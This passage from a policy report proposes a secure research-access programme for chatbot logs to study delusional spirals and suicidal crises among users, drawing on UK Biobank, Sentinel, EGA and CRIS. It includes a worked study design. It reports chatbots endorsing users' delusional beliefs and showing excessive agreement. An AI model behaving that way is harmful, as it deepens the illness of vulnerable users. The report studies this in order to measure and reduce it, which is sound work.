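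There is a serious argument against contacting anyone. People confide in chatbots partly because no human is listening. If researchers call them or send the police, participants may drop out or censor themselves, and those at highest risk may never enrol. Contact could also make the illness worse. Three of the 19 people in Moore and colleagues' study felt that they were being watched, and a call from a stranger who had read their chats would confirm that feeling.

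The argument against contacting participants is strong enough to rule out contact over old messages or flags that no one has checked. It is much weaker when someone has written that they will die tonight and the team has their phone number. Researchers can also protect trust by explaining the limits of confidentiality at the start, letting participants name the person to call, and having a clinician they have already met make the call. Asking about suicide is not dangerous in itself, and Moore and colleagues cite evidence that talking about suicidal thoughts can help patients.

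Contact through the company is harder to arrange. Moore and colleagues note that in August 2025 OpenAI described plans to pass chats to human reviewers when a user indicates a risk of physical harm, so a route for urgent cases may already exist. They also suggest that crisis responders could join a flagged chat, because many participants went through repeated crises and a helpline number may not work for everyone. This is worth testing, but someone with delusions about the company may react badly to a message from its staff.

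Researchers could avoid most emergencies by studying only chats that are at least six months old. Users would lose no help that they would otherwise have had, though the delay may look like choosing not to know. It is a good choice for a historical study, but a team that follows people in real time can't use a delay to escape responsibility for what it reads.

### Recruiting and following patients

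Clinicians are also most likely to meet patients who would never join a support group or answer an online advertisement. But many don't yet ask about chatbots, which limited what researchers could find in the health records in Tennessee and Denmark.

Hudon, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI*, offer a set of interview questions on five subjects:

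| Subject | What the clinician might ask about |
|---|---|
| AI use | Which tools the patient uses, how often, and what private information they share |
| Why | What the patient gets from AI that they don't get elsewhere |
| Attachment | How the patient feels when they can't use it |
| Reality and risk | Whether it has changed their beliefs or treatment decisions, and whether they have discussed suicide with it |
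| Effect on functioning | Whether it has affected their sleep, work or relationships |

Hudon and colleagues point out that a note such as "uses ChatGPT" is nearly useless. Their example note records how many hours a day the patient uses the chatbot and why, whether the patient prefers AI to people, and any effect on beliefs, treatment or daily life. Notes like this would make later searches of health records far more informative.

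AWARE is a teaching aid that nobody has validated, and it does not assess the risk of suicide or violence. A patient who has discussed suicide with a chatbot still needs a standard risk assessment. Hudon and colleagues want clinicians to adapt the depth of questioning to each patient. That is good clinical practice, but if clinicians ask in detail only when a patient has delusions about AI, the records will exaggerate the link between chatbots and psychosis. A study needs clinicians to ask every new patient the same few questions, such as which chatbots they use, for how long each day, and when heavy use began.

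Clinicians can invite patients to donate their chatbot logs, ideally after they recover. They should invite all eligible patients, including those who found chatbots helpful or barely used them. A researcher who is not involved in the patient's care should ask for consent, because patients may worry that refusing will affect their treatment. The logs should go to the study and not into the medical record, unless the patient wants their doctor to have them.

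Finally, clinicians can confirm what happened to a participant. A diagnosis in the medical notes is a start, but a structured interview by an independent clinician is better. That clinician should date the first symptoms before seeing the chat log. Otherwise, they may date the illness from the first strange conversation, and it will seem to have begun after the chatbot use even if it began before. Relatives can often help with the date, since they may have noticed poor sleep or withdrawal well before the patient did.

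### People with lived experience

People who have been through a delusional spiral know things that clinicians may miss, such as which private phrases meant that a story had become real to them. They can help write the definitions, test the consent form and judge whether a phone call would help or frighten someone. Spring Health took comments from people with lived experience while developing the test that Bentley evaluated. Researchers should pay for such advice and ask for it before they finalize the protocol.

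An advisory panel should include members of the Human Line Project, but no single group can speak for everyone. The panel should also include people who think the chatbot played little part in their illness, people whom a chatbot helped through a crisis, and relatives. Panel members shouldn't have to read other people's chats, because reading them could be distressing and would expose more private material.

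### Protecting the staff

Reading about suicide, abuse and violence for weeks can harm the readers. Bentley's raters read only simulated conversations, and they had access to their employer's usual mental health support. Real logs will be harder to read, especially when the reader knows that the user died.

Teams should limit daily reading time, hide images by default, and let readers decline particular subjects without explaining why. Readers also need regular supervision from someone who doesn't manage their performance. These limits add to the cost of a study, so budgets shouldn't assume that clinicians will read full time. If each clinician reads for at most 15 hours a week, 44 weeks a year, the 5,577 hours of full double reading would occupy eight or nine clinicians for a year.

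### Who pays the clinicians?

Bentley's six raters worked for Spring Health, which made the test they were helping to validate, and they rated the conversations as part of their jobs. They worked independently and didn't know which chatbot they were rating. This protected against favouring one chatbot, but not against wanting their employer's test to succeed. Bentley rightly calls for outside validation of later versions.

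More than 170 clinicians contributed to OpenAI's October 2025 work, but the company decided which results to publish. The clinicians' advice can still be good, and barring everyone who has worked with an AI company from this research would exclude many of the clinicians with the most relevant experience.

A reasonable compromise is to let such clinicians advise on definitions but not decide which records count as cases. The same rule should cover clinicians who act as paid experts for families suing the companies. An independent funder should pay the adjudicators by the hour, whatever they find.

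## How should an access programme be organised?

Someone has to hold the logs, decide who may use them, and check what researchers take out. Otherwise a stranger could borrow a login and copy the data, and clinicians and de-identification software couldn't protect anyone. Health researchers have managed similarly sensitive records this way for years.

### Four models from health research

| Model | Where the data sit | Who approves access | What leaves | Main weakness |
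|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank | On a cloud platform, with older copies at many institutions | UK Biobank | Results files | Until April 2026, nobody checked the files |
| Sentinel (US) | With the insurers and healthcare providers that collected them | The US drug regulator, the FDA | Mostly totals | It can't answer questions about things the records omit |
| European Genome-phenome Archive | In a central archive, then on researchers' own computers | A committee chosen by the institution that deposited the data | Whole datasets | The archive can't see what happens after a download |
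| CRIS (South London) | Inside one National Health Service (NHS) trust | A patient-led committee | Research results | It covers one trust's patients, and its software can miss names |

The Center for Humane Technology cites the first three as evidence that other fields have solved this problem, which gives UK Biobank, at least, too much credit.

UK Biobank holds health data on 500,000 volunteers. From 2012, approved researchers could download de-identified data if their institution signed a contract to protect the data and later delete them. In 2024 UK Biobank moved most researchers to a cloud platform and banned them from downloading individual participants' records. They could still download their results, but UK Biobank (2026) admitted in its oversight committee's report that nobody checked whether those files contained participants' records. The campaign group medConfidential had already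 pointed out the missing check in *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (March 2026).

On 14 April 2026, an anonymous researcher warned UK Biobank that someone was selling its data on Xianyu, a Chinese online marketplace. UK Biobank found three listings and traced them to research projects at Chinese hospitals. In two cases, the lead researcher said someone outside the project had used a registered colleague's account. UK Biobank could not verify these claims. It believes nobody bought the data, although its contractor obtained one dataset that appeared to be real.

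UK Biobank closed the platform on 23 April, cutting off thousands of researchers who had done nothing wrong. *UKB-RAP* (Collins, 2026) describes a plan for a phased reopening from September, at first without downloads. On 22 October UK Biobank was still waiting for official approval, according to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026). The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) advertises a briefing on the "staged reopening" for 16 December.

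The new platform can't protect copies that researchers downloaded earlier, and about 700 institutions had not confirmed deleting theirs. A chatbot programme should therefore never send out copies of conversations, even in its first year.

**Sentinel**, which the FDA uses to look for side effects of medicines, almost entirely avoids sharing copies of records. Insurers and healthcare providers put their records into a common format, and a coordinating centre sends them all the same program. Each runs the program on its own computers and usually returns only totals.

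Chatbot companies could each run the same analysis on their own data, as insurers do in Sentinel, the US Food and Drug Administration's system for monitoring drug safety. This would make their products much easier to compare. But an insurer has little reason to hide a drug's side effects, whereas a chatbot company would be reporting on its own product, so a chatbot version would need outside checks that Sentinel can largely do without.

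The European Genome-phenome Archive stores genetic and clinical data from thousands of studies. A committee for each dataset decides whether a request fits what the participants agreed to. This check is worth copying, because some chatbot users will agree to research on delusions but not to linkage with their health records. The archive also lets researchers download data, which an access programme should avoid because of the problems UK Biobank found with downloads.

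**CRIS** (Clinical Record Interactive Search), run by the large psychiatric NHS trust South London and Maudsley, is the closest match to chatbot conversations because it contains free text. UK Biobank never gives researchers the free text of clinical notes, since it could identify people. In CRIS, software masks the names and addresses from each patient's file wherever they appear in the notes. Researchers then search the notes inside the trust's network. Patients can opt out, and a patient-led committee reviews each project.

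CRIS is good evidence that researchers can use psychiatric text without taking copies away, but chat logs would need stricter controls. A chatbot company could mask a user's name and email address, but it has no list of the user's relatives to mask. Clinical notes are also a professional's summary, which usually reveals less than months of a patient's own messages.

### How a secure research environment works

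In a secure research environment, the data stay on a protected server and researchers work on them remotely:

1. The researcher logs in with a personal account and sees only the data approved for that project.
2. The researcher analyses the data with software already on the server, without internet access or any way to copy text out.
3. To take out a table or chart, the researcher sends it to a checker.
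4. The checker looks for individual records, small groups and identifying details, then releases the file or sends it back.

The "Five Safes" is a widely used test for data access programmes. Britain's Office for National Statistics published the first version, with four parts, in 2003. UK Biobank says it followed the framework, but its original answers to the last two parts were weak.

| Part of the test | UK Biobank's original answer | A stricter answer for chat logs |
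|---|---|---|
| Safe data | De-identify the records | De-identify the logs, but still treat them as personal data |
| Safe projects | Approve only health research in the public interest | Also approve only as much access as the question needs |
| Safe people | Vet every researcher | Also tie each login to one person's physical security key |
| Safe settings | Have the institution sign a contract with security terms | Keep the logs in a secure research environment from the first day |
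| Safe outputs | Review researchers' publications | Check every file before it leaves |

Reviewing a publication can't show what other data a researcher took. Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, uses the UK Biobank case to argue that oversight must continue after approval and that institutions should be accountable for later use of the data. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre thinks the most important change is ending downloads of individual records.

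Checking files by hand is expensive for UK Biobank, which estimated that it would need more than 80 full-time staff. It had 28,582 researchers on its mailing list when it closed the platform, so that is roughly one checker for every 350 researchers. At the same ratio, a chatbot programme with 1,000 researchers would need about three checkers. It might need six, because text is harder to check than tables, but that cost does not justify opening the programme without checks.

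### What others have proposed for chatbot data

The Center for Humane Technology proposes two ways to give researchers access. In the first, AI companies would build a shared system that lets researchers put the same query to several of them. Researchers now need contacts inside a company even to ask, and may hesitate to publish results that embarrass a company whose goodwill they depend on. In the second, users would donate their chats to trusted researchers with one click. Companies could not block this as easily, but people who donate may differ from those who don't.

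The Center wants to pursue both routes, and both need an agreed list of data fields and a common standard for protecting users' identities. This plan is sensible, but as the Center admits, the first route depends on the companies' willingness to cooperate.

Moore and colleagues want companies to put anonymised records of adverse events, such as suicidal crises, into secure repositories for researchers and public health authorities. They also want the repositories to include borderline cases, which could reveal early warning signs, and want companies to publish their safety results, whether favourable or not. A repository like this would be very useful for studying how spirals develop. But it would contain no conversations from ordinary users for comparison, so researchers couldn't use it to estimate how common the harms are. Companies would also decide which events to include.

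Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science, which advises the state legislature, suggests in *AI Chatbots* (2026) making companies report adverse incidents to two state health agencies, with civil penalties imposed by the attorney general's office. It also suggests that local mental health services collect data on crises linked to digital harms, which would provide a check on the companies' reports. However, the commission acknowledges that Virginia has no oversight agency with the technical expertise to implement such a law.

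Other proposals do not involve sharing logs. In *How Collaboration Can Enable Action on AI and Mental Health*, Leibowicz and Saltz (2026) suggest that when privacy or liability prevents companies from sharing data, they could still share patterns they have noticed and safeguards they have tested. This would be quicker, but outsiders could not check the patterns. In Stanford University's *Regulating AI Chatbots Used for Therapy and Emotional Support*, four members of the team behind the donated-log study call for independent evaluators and auditor access to models. An auditor could test how a model replies, but could not find out what happened to its users.

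The British taskforce on social media data wants an independent body, which comes closest to a full programme. Gardener points out that this body would give researchers and companies one organisation to deal with.

### Who should hold the data?

| Host | Main advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot company | The logs never move, and its staff understand them | It can choose the questions, omit data or end the programme |
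| A university | It has researchers, clinicians and an ethics board | It may depend on company money, and its own staff compete for access |
| A regulator | It can demand data and fine companies | It may lack expertise, and users may not want the state to hold their chats |
| An independent trust | Its only job is to protect the data and support research | It can't make companies cooperate unless the law helps |

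An independent trust is the best host for an access programme, as long as a regulator can enforce its requests. But independence alone doesn't make data safe. UK Biobank is an independent charity with an ethics committee and respected scientists, and it still left out the check it needed to keep its data safe.

The company should keep the original logs and run simple counts itself, as in Sentinel. The trust should receive copies only for studies that need individual records, and only for the users sampled. This limits what a thief could steal from the trust, although the programme would still depend on the company to run the counts correctly.

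### Rules for a workable programme

No organisation has proposed the following programme as a whole. It is a synthesis of the health models and the chatbot proposals, and its deadlines and amounts are suggestions. It would have four tiers of access:

| Tier | What researchers can use | Who or what reads the chats | Users' permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Counts | Totals from a query that the company runs | Software | Notice and a chance to opt out |
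| 2. Coded histories | Each user's message times, model versions and labels, without the text | Software | Notice and a chance to opt out |
| 3. Text | De-identified passages | Clinicians and trained researchers | Consent, or a waiver from an ethics board |
| 4. Linked text | Passages joined to a survey or health record | Clinicians and trained researchers | Consent |

Tiers 2 to 4 would exist only inside the trust's secure research environment. Researchers would have to use the lowest tier that could answer their question. For example, a study of night-time use could use Tier 2, because it needs times but no text.

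The other rules each respond to something that has already gone wrong:

| Subject | Rule | Failure it responds to |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Any qualified researcher may apply if an institution takes responsibility for them. They must disclose company funding, and no funder may control the results. | Meta's 2020 election studies drew only on people from an earlier programme. |
| Application | One form covers every company. The trust asks for missing documents within 10 working days and decides within 60. A separate panel hears appeals within 30. | The first applicants under Article 40 waited months, and one team failed partly over the language of its documents. |
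| Complete data | An independent auditor tests the data before anyone analyses them. | Facebook's link data left out many US users. |
| Funding | Companies pay a levy based on their number of users, fixed for five years, into a fund they don't control. | Social Science One's funders withdrew when the data failed to arrive. |
| Publication | The company has 20 working days to point out privacy risks and errors, but has no veto. The trust publishes a summary if the researchers don't. | OpenAI encourages its grantees to publish but does not require it. |
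| Withdrawal | A company gives 12 months' notice before ending access, and approved studies may finish. | Twitter ended free access that projects relied on. |
| Security | Researchers use personal security keys, and checkers inspect every file. | Outsiders used registered researchers' accounts to export UK Biobank data. |
| Breaches | The trust tells affected people within three days of confirming a breach. | UK Biobank sent its last letters 23 days after the first warning. |
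| Penalties | The trust bans researchers who misuse data, and the regulator fines companies that deliver late or incomplete data. | Facebook delivered its promised dataset nearly two years after announcing it. |

The auditor could test completeness by opening ordinary-looking accounts, holding known conversations on them, and checking whether they appear in the company's data. If the company has left out a share *m* of accounts at random, the chance that *k* test accounts reveal the gap is

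1 − (1 − *m*)<sup>*k*</sup>

If 5% of accounts were missing from the company's data, 60 test accounts would reveal the gap about 95% of the time. But a company might omit a particular group, as Facebook did, so the test accounts should vary in age, country and subject. The auditor should also compare the company's data with logs that users have donated, because test accounts can't imitate months of real distress. For Tier 1, the auditor would need to rerun some of the queries on the company's computers.

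Penalties for institutions are harder to get right. UK Biobank suspended a major US university because one researcher was careless with data. This gives universities a strong reason to supervise their staff, but it also punishes colleagues who followed the rules. It would be fairer to suspend the project at once, and the whole institution only if it had ignored warnings or failed to supervise its researchers.

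Any AI models that researchers train on the logs should also stay on the server. UK Biobank's oversight committee warned that someone might be able to make a trained model reproduce its training data, and a model file would be hard for a checker to inspect.

### One study from application to publication

Suppose a company replaces its default model, and a university team wants to know whether the update changed the rate of delusional spirals. The team applies that week and publishes its analysis plan. The team needs Tier 2 access to find possible spirals and Tier 3 access to confirm them.

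The team requests a random sample of 300,000 people who used the chatbot in the 12 weeks before the update and another 300,000 from the 12 weeks after it. The records include message times, model versions, system instructions, memory and safety interventions. The team defines a spiral as the user and the chatbot both endorsing the same delusional belief on at least three days within two weeks, and counts each spiral in the period when it began.

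The trust and an ethics board review the study at the same time. Users receive notice and can opt out of the software analysis. The ethics board would have to waive the consent requirement for the passages that clinicians read, and the team would first have to show that studying volunteers would give a misleading answer.

In the clinical stage, software labels the messages and flags possible spirals. Two clinicians then read up to 360 messages from each flagged user, and a third settles disagreements. The team hides dates and model versions from the clinicians, who may still recognise a model's style. The team also needs a protocol for signs of danger, even though the newest messages are about ten weeks old by then.

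The numbers below are based on an assumed rise in the true rate from 5 to 7 users in 10,000. The software catches 90% of spirals and wrongly flags 0.1% of other users. Each clinician recognises 90% of real spirals and rejects 95% of false flags, and their mistakes are independent.

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Users sampled | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| True spirals | 150 | 210 |
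| Users flagged by software | 435 | 489 |
| Spirals confirmed by clinicians | 133 | 186 |

The clinicians' counts give a rate ratio of 186/133, or 1.40, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.12 to 1.75. The software's flags alone would give a ratio of 1.12 (0.99 to 1.28), because false flags are equally common in both periods and pull the ratio towards 1. A team without clinicians could easily miss a 40% increase.

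The clinicians would also read passages from 276 users who scored just below the cutoff, to see whether the software misses more spirals with one model than with the other. That brings the total to 1,200 users. If each reading takes an hour, the work would take about 2,500 hours, including the third readings. Ten clinicians reading 15 hours a week would need 17 weeks.

At the output check, the team asks to take out counts, rate ratios and measures of agreement between clinicians, but no quotations. The trust doesn't release counts below 10. Before the update there were about 11 confirmed spirals a week, so some weekly counts would fall below that limit, and the team reports four-week totals instead.

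| Stage | Estimated weeks after application |
|---|---|
| The trust and ethics board review the study, while the company's logs cover the 12 weeks after the update | 1–12 |
| The company extracts the data, and the auditor tests them | 13–18 |
| Software labels the messages | 19–22 |
| Clinicians read the passages | 23–39 |
| The team analyses the results, and the trust checks the files | 40–44 |
| The company comments, and the team publishes | 45–48 |

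Eleven months is optimistic for a first attempt because it leaves no time for an appeal or a second data extraction. As in any before-and-after study, something else could have changed in the same weeks, so the team should also check the weekly trend inside the secure environment and use a randomised comparison group if the company kept one.

### Objections

**Users may stop confiding in chatbots.** This would be a loss for people who have nobody else to talk to. UK Biobank's experience is mildly reassuring. By 22 May 2026, only 158 of its 500,000 participants had confirmed that they were withdrawing because of the sale listings. But its participants had volunteered for research, and withdrawing took some effort, while a chatbot user can just say less. UK Biobank also found that the people most upset had first heard the news from the media.

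A company could test whether the programme changes what users write by announcing it to randomly chosen groups at different times. If users who had received the notice wrote less about suicide or loneliness than those who had not, the trust could pause the programme and reconsider it. Users should also be able to exclude a single conversation from the programme and still use the chatbot.

**Companies may look less hard for harm if the findings can be used against them in court.** A company that never measures delusions has no damaging figures to disclose. Requiring every large company to make the same basic measurements would partly address this serious problem, because none could gain an advantage by not measuring.

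Lawmakers could also limit how courts use the programme's findings. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the cause of an accident can't serve as evidence in a civil lawsuit for damages, though its factual findings can. A similar rule could cover the programme's conclusions about cause. It should not cover the original logs or the company's own documents, because families such as the Raines would then lose evidence they can seek today.

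**Someone may steal or subpoena the research copies, even if they are kept in a secure research environment.** In the worked study, the trust would hold records of up to 600,000 people, so it should delete the text of unflagged users as soon as the team has finished checking for missed cases. It should delete the rest when the journal no longer needs it. A Certificate of Confidentiality would help against US subpoenas, but not against hackers or foreign courts.

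A start-up with 50,000 users can't afford a data team, and a heavy levy would favour the largest companies. The trust could charge small firms nothing and give them free software for storing logs in the standard format and running Tier 1 queries. But these firms should still have to give researchers some access, because a small companion app may carry more risk per user than a large general chatbot. If Tier 1 results suggested serious harm, the levy fund could pay for a closer study.

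**The findings may arrive after the model has been withdrawn.** This will often happen with an 11-month study, but a finding about memory or excessive agreement may still apply to later models. The trust could also approve a study design once and let the team repeat it after every major update. If extraction then took one week and labelling two, the first software counts would be ready about 15 weeks after an update. Those counts could reveal a doubling of spirals, but detecting a 40% increase would probably have to wait for the clinicians' results.
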